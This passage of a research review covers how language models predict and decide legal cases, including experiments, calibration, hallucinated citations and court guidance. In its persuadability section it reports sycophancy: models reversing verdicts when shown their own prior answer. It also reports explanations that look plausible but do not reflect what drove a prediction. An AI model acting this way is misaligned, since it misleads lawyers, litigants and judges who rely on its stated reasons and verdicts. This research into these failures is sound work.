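GPT-4o scored six points higher than in 2024, so part of the difference between the two tests comes from the questions or prompts. These models are also well behind the current ones.

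A model can score well with little knowledge of the law. The wrong options come from other cases, so it can often reject them because they do not fit the facts. In a case about a violent husband, GPT-4o rejected an option about confinement in a mental hospital as "unrelated to specific case facts". The test also supplies the argument up to that point, which a lawyer would have to construct.

Yu and colleagues could look for the causes of DeepSeek-R1's errors because, unlike OpenAI's models, it shows its reasoning. In Chinese sentencing cases, they found that it had sometimes applied outdated law or relied on the sentence in a poorly matched past case. When a GPT model predicts the wrong prison term, the user sees only that term and any justification in the answer.

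### Explanations in Indian cases

Researchers working on Indian judgments have often scored explanations by their similarity to text written by a court or an expert. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) compared machine explanations with experts' and had legal experts rate a sample of 50 cases. *NyayaRAG* (2025) combined a similarity measure with a model grader and experts' ratings of factual accuracy, legal relevance and completeness. Similarity alone can mislead because explanations that state opposite results can share most of their words, as in "the appeal fails because the notice was late" and "the appeal succeeds because the notice was not late".

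In *Vichara* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did better on automatic measures, but three practising advocates preferred GPT-4o-mini's explanations. The advocates, who had seven to eight years' experience, rated clarity, usefulness and how well each explanation linked the facts to the predicted outcome. An explanation can do well on all three even if the prediction is wrong. The advocates rated only one run of each model, so it is unclear whether their preference would hold if the models wrote the explanations again.

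### Testing whether the reasons drove the prediction

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses the established distinction between plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect what the model relied on. In law, a plausible but unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled.

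Changing a deciding fact, as in the test for memorised outcomes, can show when a model's stated reason is not what decided its prediction. Suppose a model gives late notice as its only reason for predicting that the buyer of the packing machine will lose. If it still predicts a loss in nearly every run after the notice is changed to be on time, the late notice did not decide its answer, or at least not alone.

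*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation of its own answer helps other models predict how it will behave. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, including GPT-5.2, misled every model that tried to use them. The tests covered tasks such as moral dilemmas and income prediction, not court cases.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested how well models grade explanations of why a request was denied. The researchers could check exactly whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed. Asked to rate whether the reasons were correct, the graders gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated the explanations that passed the exact check from those that failed. They scored 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked instead whether changing the named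 facts would reverse the denial, one grader, OpenAI's Luna, scored 0.96. Court cases rarely allow such an exact check, so a lawyer would have to decide whether the changed facts should lead to a different judgment.

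## What sways a GPT model asked to decide a case

Most tests so far have asked a model what a court would do. A user can also ask what the court should do, and the correct answer may be different. Suppose a worker misses a tribunal's three-month deadline by two days because she was in hospital. A model asked to decide the case may apply the deadline and reject her claim, but a model asked to predict the result should allow for tribunals that accept such late claims.

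*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges. Its six experiments used short case descriptions and produced about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. The human participants balanced law and justice. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision instead of making one made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

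*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that an accurate forecast is not a legal judgment, because even a system that correctly predicted how a good judge would rule would rely on correlations, for instance between patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is an objection to AI judges, and it matters less to a litigant who only wants to know the likely result.

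### A war crimes appeal, decided 100 times

Posner and Saran used their war crimes appeal, whose two longest documents GPT-4o received only in summary, to compare the model's decisions with those of judges. The case comes from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, for aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question is whether someone who supplies an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if the help was "specifically directed" at them. Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the experiment, varied two things:

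- **The defendant.** He was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
- **The precedent.** One earlier appeal decision held that specific direction is not required, which favours affirming the conviction. The other held that it is required, which favours reversing it.

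This gives four versions of the case. Posner and Saran treat sympathy for the defendant as legally irrelevant, although they concede that a judge might see remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent. The precedent is relevant but not binding.

Each of the 31 federal judges decided one version within an hour, and 91 law students took part in a later experiment. GPT-4o, instructed to act as an appeals judge, decided each version 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction, calculated from Posner and Saran's published differences and regression results.

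| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs when the precedent favoured affirming and in 76% when it favoured reversing. The students' figures were 92% and 60%. Sympathy for the defendant made little difference to GPT-4o or the students. The judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56% of the time, while precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. They even affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing. Posner and Saran think this last result may be due to the small sample of only about eight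 judges for each version.

GPT-4o followed precedent only in part. It affirmed three times out of four even when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming, because appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review and its training texts probably reflect this.

When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured affirming, GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs, while most judges reversed. A lawyer who treated the 25 identical answers as a near-certain forecast would have been wrong about most judges.

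The written reasons do not explain the difference. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its answers, the judges in 61% and the students in 63%. Nobody mentioned sympathy, not even the judges it apparently influenced. A model trained on published judgments would therefore have little chance to learn about this influence. The reasons contradicted the decision in three of the judges' answers and in none of GPT-4o's.

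### Prompting the model to behave like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o's answers closer to the judges'. First they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. The average, 71%, is close to the actual rate, 74% of 31 judges. But the judges' rate ranged from 40% to 100% between versions, while GPT-4o's forecasts hardly changed. Part of the error may arise because the prompt asked about judges of the war crimes tribunal, while the comparison group was US federal judges.

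Next they told GPT-4o to consider sympathy because real judges often do, but sympathy still had no significant effect. In its reasons, the model mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but wrote that it did not excuse his crimes. The effect of precedent disappeared, however, which brought the affirmance rates slightly closer to the judges', but not because of sympathy.

Another prompt used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. When the precedent favoured affirming, GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would affirm in Horvat's appeal, two would reverse and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time.

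GPT-4o followed precedent more closely when asked to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court was right. This suggests that its tendency to affirm came partly from the role of appeals judge. The scholar prompt also produced a sympathy effect, which Posner and Saran count as a step towards human judging. But as they describe it, the model was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did. They also warn that small changes in wording can alter a model's output, so some of these differences may be unrelated to the content of the instructions.

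### Newer models and a second case

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other temperatures and models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's affirmance rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60.

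The two exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1. At a temperature of 1.0, it responded to both precedent and sympathy, and its rates were within 7 points of the judges' on average, closer than any other model's. At 0.7, the average gap was 25 points, and precedent had the opposite effect, with the model affirming less often when the precedent favoured affirming.

They also tested GPT-4o and other models on a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. The question was whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages for harm such as pain, or that of Nebraska, which does not. The answer depended on whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Neither the law nor sympathy influenced the judges significantly, while the models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy. According to a lecture by Posner, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges'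 Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), the models applied the rules without mistakes, but the judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

Posner and Saran caution that the 100 runs of GPT-4o are not equivalent to 100 judges. Judges differ in experience and outlook, while repeated runs of one model differ only through random word choice. Ten thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of how GPT-4o decides this appeal, but no information about other models or cases.

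Answers can vary far more between models than between runs of the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Running GPT-5 repeatedly would not reveal this disagreement.

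### A better judge or a law student

Formalists think judges should decide cases by applying legal rules to the facts. Legal realists think policy, morality and personal views also shape judgments, and some think this is often good. GPT-4o and the students are closer to formalism, and the judges are closer to realism.

Many readers of the experiment concluded that GPT-4o was the better judge because it disregarded an irrelevant factor. Posner and Saran take this argument seriously. They cite a study of bail in New York, where judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical program predicted this risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because they also considered factors the law excluded, such as the seriousness of the offence.

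Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions depend on a single measurable quantity, and they value a judge's ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They mainly argue that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that few people would want students as judges. But students may be unsuited to judging for other reasons, such as inexperience with witnesses or managing a trial, and could still be right to follow precedent in this appeal. The experiment has no agreed correct answer, so it shows how GPT-4o differs from judges but not which decided better.

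The cause of the formalism is also uncertain. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT models learn the "official story" of judging from texts in which judges present their decisions as following from rules. Whatever the cause, if judges sometimes depart from the rules for reasons they do not write down, a model that sticks to the rules will predict the wrong result in those cases, even if its legal reasoning is sound.

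### When the better advocate wins

Judges also hear arguments from both sides. They should be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend too heavily on which side has the more skilful lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this at Maynooth University and University College Dublin in three steps:

1. They chose 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. OpenAI's o1 model condensed the judges' opinions into the facts and the main legal question.
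2. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides, 1,200 arguments in all.
3. Software repeatedly picked a case and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. Twenty model set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-nano with different amounts of reasoning, then decided who should win.

The software assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. For two advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

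p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If GPT-5.1 wins 75 of 100 contests against GPT-4o, p is 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate exceeds 50%.

Advocates could sway the decision in all 20 set-ups. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which model decided. When GPT-5.1 decided, the stronger advocate won 60% to 62% of the time on average, and 68% to 73% of the time in the most unequal pair. With a version of DeepSeek's model, the most extreme set-up, the stronger advocate in that pair won about 90% of the time.

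The lowest scores partly reflect chance. The formula does not account for which advocate is ahead, so a model unaffected by the arguments would still score about 0.04 with 100 contests per pair. The lowest average score was 0.08.

An advocate may win by making a better legal point or by presenting the same point better. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal content had some influence, but the margin was usually small and only one result was statistically significant on its own.

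Models and people also differed on which arguments were good. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. GPT-4o's arguments consistently swayed the deciding models least, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are weak evidence about what a judge would find convincing.

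Suttle and Lillis warn that AI decision-makers could favour parties with better lawyers or better AI tools, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026). Human judges may have the same weakness, but the researchers did not test any, so their results do not show whether GPT-5.1 is more easily swayed than a judge.

### Changing the order of the arguments

A low persuadability score can mean that a model sticks to a considered view or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. To find out why, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which should not affect the result. GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts.

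Some verdicts would change by chance even if the order stayed the same. Suttle and Lillis also had each model decide the cases repeatedly without arguments and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. If that share is c, two runs of the same prompt will disagree between 1 − c and 2c(1 − c) of the time, depending on how the variation is spread across cases. The table's last column gives this range.

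| Model | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped | Changes expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 11–20% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 31% | 14–24% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18% | 3–6% |

Chance alone could explain the changes for GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, but order probably had an effect in the other four set-ups. The comparison is rough because answers may vary by a different amount when the prompt contains arguments. Repeating each prompt in its original order would have been a better control.

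Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. Each model decided a case without arguments and then received only an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in 17% to 19% of cases, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its decision in 82%. GPT-5-nano's low score in the main test therefore probably came from failing to weigh the arguments against each other rather than from resistance to persuasion.

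Including the model's own first answer in the prompt also affected how often it changed its decision. GPT-5.1 did so less often, in 6% to 11% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget did so in 55%, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer who replies "but surely the notice was late" to a model's first answer may therefore get a different verdict without adding a new fact or legal point.

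### Which judge a prediction is about

Human verdicts also depend on who decides. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) examined 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both, a question on which French law gives judges little guidance. Meta's Llama 3.3 extracted facts from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for and any history of abuse, and conventional programs predicted the outcome from those facts.

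Zambrano trained one set of programs for each of 13 presiding judges, using only that judge's 308 to 824 rulings, and a general set on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best judge-specific program reached an F1 of 92.85 out of 100, compared with 82.63 for the general one. The judge-specific programs did not predict other judges' rulings well. The general program had far more examples, so it should have done at least as well if judges applied the law identically.

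The ten-point gap probably overstates the effect. The 92.85 score is the best among several programs for 13 judges, and each test covered only about 60 to 165 rulings, so luck probably played a part. Most of the 13 judges sat in one city, so a program may have learned the habits of the local court or the kinds of family that live there. The facts also came from finished judgments, and one of them, whether each parent was fit to care for the child, may be the judge's own conclusion.

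Two judges served overlapping terms at the same court in Lyon. One placed the child with the mother in 75% of rulings and the other in 65%. Even this difference could arise because they heard different cases.

If the judge matters, a prediction about "the court" is an average over the judges who might hear the case. When judge j has a probability w_j of getting the case and a probability p_j of ruling for the client, the client's chance is

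P = Σ_j w_j × p_j.

Suppose a case has an equal chance of going to a judge who would rule for the father 80% of the time and to one who would do so 30% of the time. The correct forecast of a ruling for the father is 55% before the court assigns a judge. Afterwards it is 80% or 30%, and a forecast still at 55% is off by 25 points either way. Over many such cases, knowing the judge would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19.

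Katz and Zamir found that GPT models' decisions varied far less than people's. When a model decides the case itself, the share of runs in which it rules for the father therefore does not reliably show what share of judges would. Stiglitz's model for the US Supreme Court avoids this problem by forecasting each justice separately.

Since 2019, France has banned the reuse of judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with random French words before linking the judges to their rulings.

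## What goes wrong when lawyers and courts rely on predictions

Suppose a customer is suing a supplier for $100,000, and the supplier offers $25,000 to settle. The customer's lawyer runs the case file through a product that uses a GPT model, which predicts a 70% chance that the customer will lose. The lawyer must now advise the customer whether to accept the offer.

### What a 70% forecast is worth

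In this invented case, each side would spend another $10,000 on a trial and could not recover it by winning. If p is the claimant's chance of winning, A the amount at stake and c the remaining cost, a trial is worth on average

V = p × A − c.

With p at 0.30, V is $20,000, so the lawyer recommends taking the $25,000. The advice changes at the point where a trial is worth as much as the offer S:

p = (S + c) / A = (25,000 + 10,000) / 100,000 = 0.35.

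The forecast is only five points away from that threshold, so a modest calibration error can make the advice wrong.

| How often claimants actually lose when the product gives 70% | Average value of a trial | Effect of accepting $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $5,000 | Gains $20,000 |
| 70% | $20,000 | Gains $5,000 |
| 60% | $30,000 | Loses $5,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | Loses $15,000 |

Stiglitz's Supreme Court model had an average calibration gap of nine points on case outcomes, which is more than the margin here.

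The lawyer can ask the vendor how many claimants lost in past cases where the product gave about a 70% chance of losing. If 28 out of 40 lost, the approximate 95% interval runs from 56% to 84%, which is too wide to help the lawyer choose between accepting and refusing. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 320 cases.

The error can be even larger if both sides trust the same prediction. If they both accept a 30% chance that the claimant wins, the supplier expects a trial to cost $40,000, and both sides would prefer any settlement between $20,000 and $40,000 to a trial. If the true chance is 50%, that range should be $40,000 to $60,000. The parties might settle for $30,000 when a fair amount was nearer $50,000, and neither would find out, because no court would decide the case.

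### The disputes that never reach a judgment

Cases that settle, or that claimants drop, leave no judgment for developers to train or test on. According to Stiglitz, the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein theorized in 1984 that parties usually do better to settle when one side is very likely to win, so most of the cases that courts decide should be close to 50–50.

The settlement example shows why. Let p_c be the claimant's own estimate of the chance of winning and p_s the supplier's estimate of the same chance. No settlement suits both sides if

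p_c × A − c > p_s × A + c, or p_c − p_s > 2c / A.

Here 2c / A is 0.20, so the case goes to trial only if the claimant puts its own chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the supplier does. Two competent lawyers will rarely disagree that much about a clear case.

The theory assumes that the parties forecast fairly well and have similar amounts at stake. A criminal defendant facing prison may fight on at odds that a company would not accept.

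Researchers have usually tested the theory with win rates, but a 50% win rate could also come from a mix of sure winners and sure losers. Stiglitz instead looked at the probabilities of reversal the Supreme Court model gave before each ruling. Most were a little above 50%, the average was 65%, and very few were near zero. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support the theory and that the tilt towards reversal comes from the justices choosing which cases to hear.

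However, a model with little information about any case would also give middling probabilities. Stiglitz reports that all of the model's predictions made with at least 75% confidence were correct. Those cases may have been more one-sided than its probabilities suggested, though the sample is small.

A model trained on judgments can mislead a lawyer because many disputes never reach a judgment. Suppose 100 buyers report defects too late. Eighty drop their claims, and the other 20 sue because they have something extra, such as an email extending the deadline. Twelve of them win. Unless the model learns how much the email mattered, it may associate late notice with a 60% chance of winning and greatly overestimate the chances of a buyer who has no such email.

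Chinese prosecutors drop cases before trial when the evidence is insufficient, the conduct was not a crime, or the suspect is guilty but does not deserve punishment. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of the defendants prosecuted since 2010. Datasets of judgments such as CAIL2018 therefore contain almost only people who were convicted.

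Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors and had models choose between prosecution and the three reasons for not prosecuting. Legal experts removed wording that revealed the decision. The table compares results on this task with results on charge prediction for 4,000 CAIL2018 cases.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
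| Charges in CAIL2018, macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Prosecutors' decisions, macro-F1 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Prosecutors' decisions, share correct | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| F1 for "insufficient evidence" | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| F1 for "not a crime" | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| F1 for "guilty without punishment" | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

GPT-5.4 did worse when choosing from four possible answers than when choosing from more than 200 charges. GPT-OSS-20B almost never recognised a lack of evidence, but it got as many decisions right as GPT-5.4 because most of the cases ended in prosecution.

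Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from "none" to "high" increased its F1 for "not a crime" from 0.54 to 0.77 but lowered it for "guilty without punishment" from 0.45 to 0.39. A decision of "guilty without punishment" depends on the prosecutor's discretion. A defence lawyer who wants to persuade a prosecutor to drop a case would learn little from a model's high score for predicting charges.

### Invented and misdescribed authorities

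A forecast usually comes with reasons that cite statutes and past cases. Models sometimes invent these, which is known as hallucination. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked general models specific questions about US federal cases and found hallucinations in 58% to 88% of the answers, depending on the model. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering did better but still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. Both studies tested older systems.

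Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, with some 90% of the decisions from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

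The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better models and tools, and does not think the number of cases is high overall. Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database held in late December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have added many older cases since then, so the figures for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

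The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and the far larger number of filings without any. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society looked at US lawyers' cases up to October 2025 and found that ChatGPT was involved in about half of the cases where the tool was identified.

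British figures are smaller. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

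Courts and arbitrators have made the same mistake, as several entries in Charlotin's database from April and May 2026 show:

- Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used nonexistent or misdescribed cases.
- A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent cases and a nonexistent scholarly work.
- India's Supreme Court asked for a sworn list of disputed citations after a lawyer alleged that an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai had cited judgments nobody could find.

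In the United States, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, PYMNTS reports.

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. Free Law Project, the US non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists, but not whether it supports the argument. Hicks also describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. If the 70% forecast depends on an overturned precedent, the advice can be wrong even when every cited case is real.

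### Whether professionals follow the model's answer

Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 38% of US federal judges who responded to a survey already used Westlaw's AI research tools, and about 29% used ChatGPT. The survey had 112 respondents from a random sample of 502, according to PYMNTS.

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but took a general course on technology and law instead of the training, and the third took only the general course. The assistant ran on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

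Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those with only the general course. A district with a median share of such judges resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. In about a fifth of requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to assess a decision or draft the reasoning, The Decoder reports. Training made judges more likely to decide the case first and use JudgeGPT only for the writing. The study did not measure how often judges accepted a wrong answer from it. Appeal rates are an indirect check, because people who cannot afford an appeal do not file one even when the ruling is wrong.

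Studies of risk scores come closer to measuring deference. These scores estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, using simple statistical formulas rather than language models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and reports no sign of over-reliance so far. In the first randomised trial in real courts, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, including cases in which they would have made the same decision anyway. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Other studies also found that judges often overrode the scores, and in one the scores' influence declined over time.

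*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4.1 assistant for reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. For each legal requirement, such as whether the creditor sued in time, the assistant answered "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and showed the supporting passages from the file. After training, 66 law students reviewed real debt cases from Los Angeles, doing half of the reviews with the assistant and half without.

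Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than unaided students and took 26% less time. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They did worst on defects the assistant did not help them find. Both groups caught only half of the six cases in which the creditor had not proved that it owned the debt.

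The students had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four, so staff may have less time to check the assistant. The students could also check each answer easily because it came with a highlighted passage, whereas a forecast of "70% chance of losing" has no passage for a lawyer to check it against.

### Who bears the errors

The Los Angeles team also tested the assistant for bias by replacing the defendant's name in 155 cases with names that people associate with different races and genders, and running each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. However, the requirements were mostly factual, which leaves little room for bias. The test did not cover addresses or spending patterns, which can also indicate race or income.

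Unequal treatment can also arise after the prediction. In one US sentencing study covered by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

Errors can also fall more heavily on one side. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond to the lawsuit, so if the court misses a defect, nobody else is likely to notice it. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. In the Chinese test, GPT-5.4 scored lowest on cases where the suspect's conduct was not a crime.

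Differences between regions are harder to measure because public records are uneven. Hicks points out that tests of legal AI mostly cover US federal courts, whose filings are in one place, although state courts receive the vast majority of cases. Local rules can change the result, as with Hunan's definition of a "huge" fraud. A single national score can hide such differences. If a product is right in 80% of 900 cases from one region and 55% of 100 cases from another, its overall accuracy is 77.5%, which doesn't warn lawyers in the second region that it is much less accurate there. Vendors should report accuracy and calibration separately for each court with enough cases.

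### Sending the file to a commercial model

To get the 70% forecast, the lawyer had to send the case file to a company's servers. The file may contain medical records, trade secrets or the lowest settlement the client would accept. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write a victim statement that would get the highest sentence.

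Communications between lawyer and client are normally privileged, so the other side cannot demand to see them. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. If other courts agree, a claimant who asks ChatGPT about the case might have to show the supplier both the question and the pessimistic answer. A lawyer whose contract requires the AI provider to keep the data confidential may be in a stronger position, but one ruling does not settle this.

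The facts of a case may identify the parties even without names, so a firm may prefer to run an open model on its own computers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, switching to an open model greatly reduced quality with GPT-OSS-20B but not with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which scored 0.74 on charges and 0.55 on prosecutors' decisions, slightly better than GPT-5.4 on both.

### Fewer unlikely claims

Accurate forecasts also have risks, but Stiglitz starts with the benefits. People can follow the law more easily if they can predict how courts will apply it, and those who cannot afford a lawyer may learn where they stand. Forecasts also encourage settlement by bringing the two sides' expectations closer together, an effect that Chen and Niblett found in an experiment. In the example, a shared forecast could close a 25-point disagreement and save the parties $20,000 in trial costs. Courts would then have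 more time for difficult cases.

Relying on predictions may mean that courts see fewer of the unlikely claims through which law changes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a claimant has a 5% chance of overturning an old rule. If a win is worth $100,000 and a trial costs $10,000, the claimant would lose $5,000 on average by going to trial, so the lawyer advises against it. If a win would also bring 200 later claimants $50,000 each, the attempt is worth $500,000 to them on average, but they do not share its cost.

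Stiglitz uses the example of Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in US public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, had doubted that enough justices would overturn the earlier rulings, and a model trained on those rulings would probably have predicted a loss. Marshall went ahead anyway. Stiglitz accepts that forecasts would slow such change rather than stop it. But most legal change comes from smaller cases in which a court distinguishes new facts from an old precedent, and these cases have no movement to pay for them when they are likely to lose.

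Settlements also produce no published opinions, which leaves lawyers with less guidance and models with less recent material to learn from, so forecasts may become less accurate. Stiglitz suggests that poorer forecasts could then lead to more trials, which would partly correct the problem. The evidence for lost precedents comes from consumer contract disputes and the spread of arbitration rather than from forecasting tools, so the size of the effect is unknown. Forecasts of unlikely claims are also hard to check, because if everyone follows the advice to drop them, there will be no rulings to test the 5% estimate against.

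Judges may feel the pressure too. Chief Justice John Roberts has said that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Judges often override risk scores, which suggests that they can resist advice. But those scores predict what a defendant will do, while a judgment forecast predicts the judge's own decision. If the judge follows the forecast, any later test will count it as correct.

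## Who is responsible: rules for courts, lawyers and developers

Most rules on AI in court hold the judge or lawyer who used a model responsible for the result, because a judge who follows a model's forecast still signs the judgment. The company that made the model has few duties towards the parties, although the European Union will regulate some court software from December 2027.

### Judges

In many legal systems, judges must decide cases themselves and give reasons that the losing side can challenge. Court guidance, most of it advisory, applies this duty to judges' use of generative AI.

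On 31 July 2025, US federal judges and their staff received interim guidance on using AI. The judiciary did not publish it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI, urges extreme caution when using it for novel legal questions, and advises independent checks of all output. It also recommends that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

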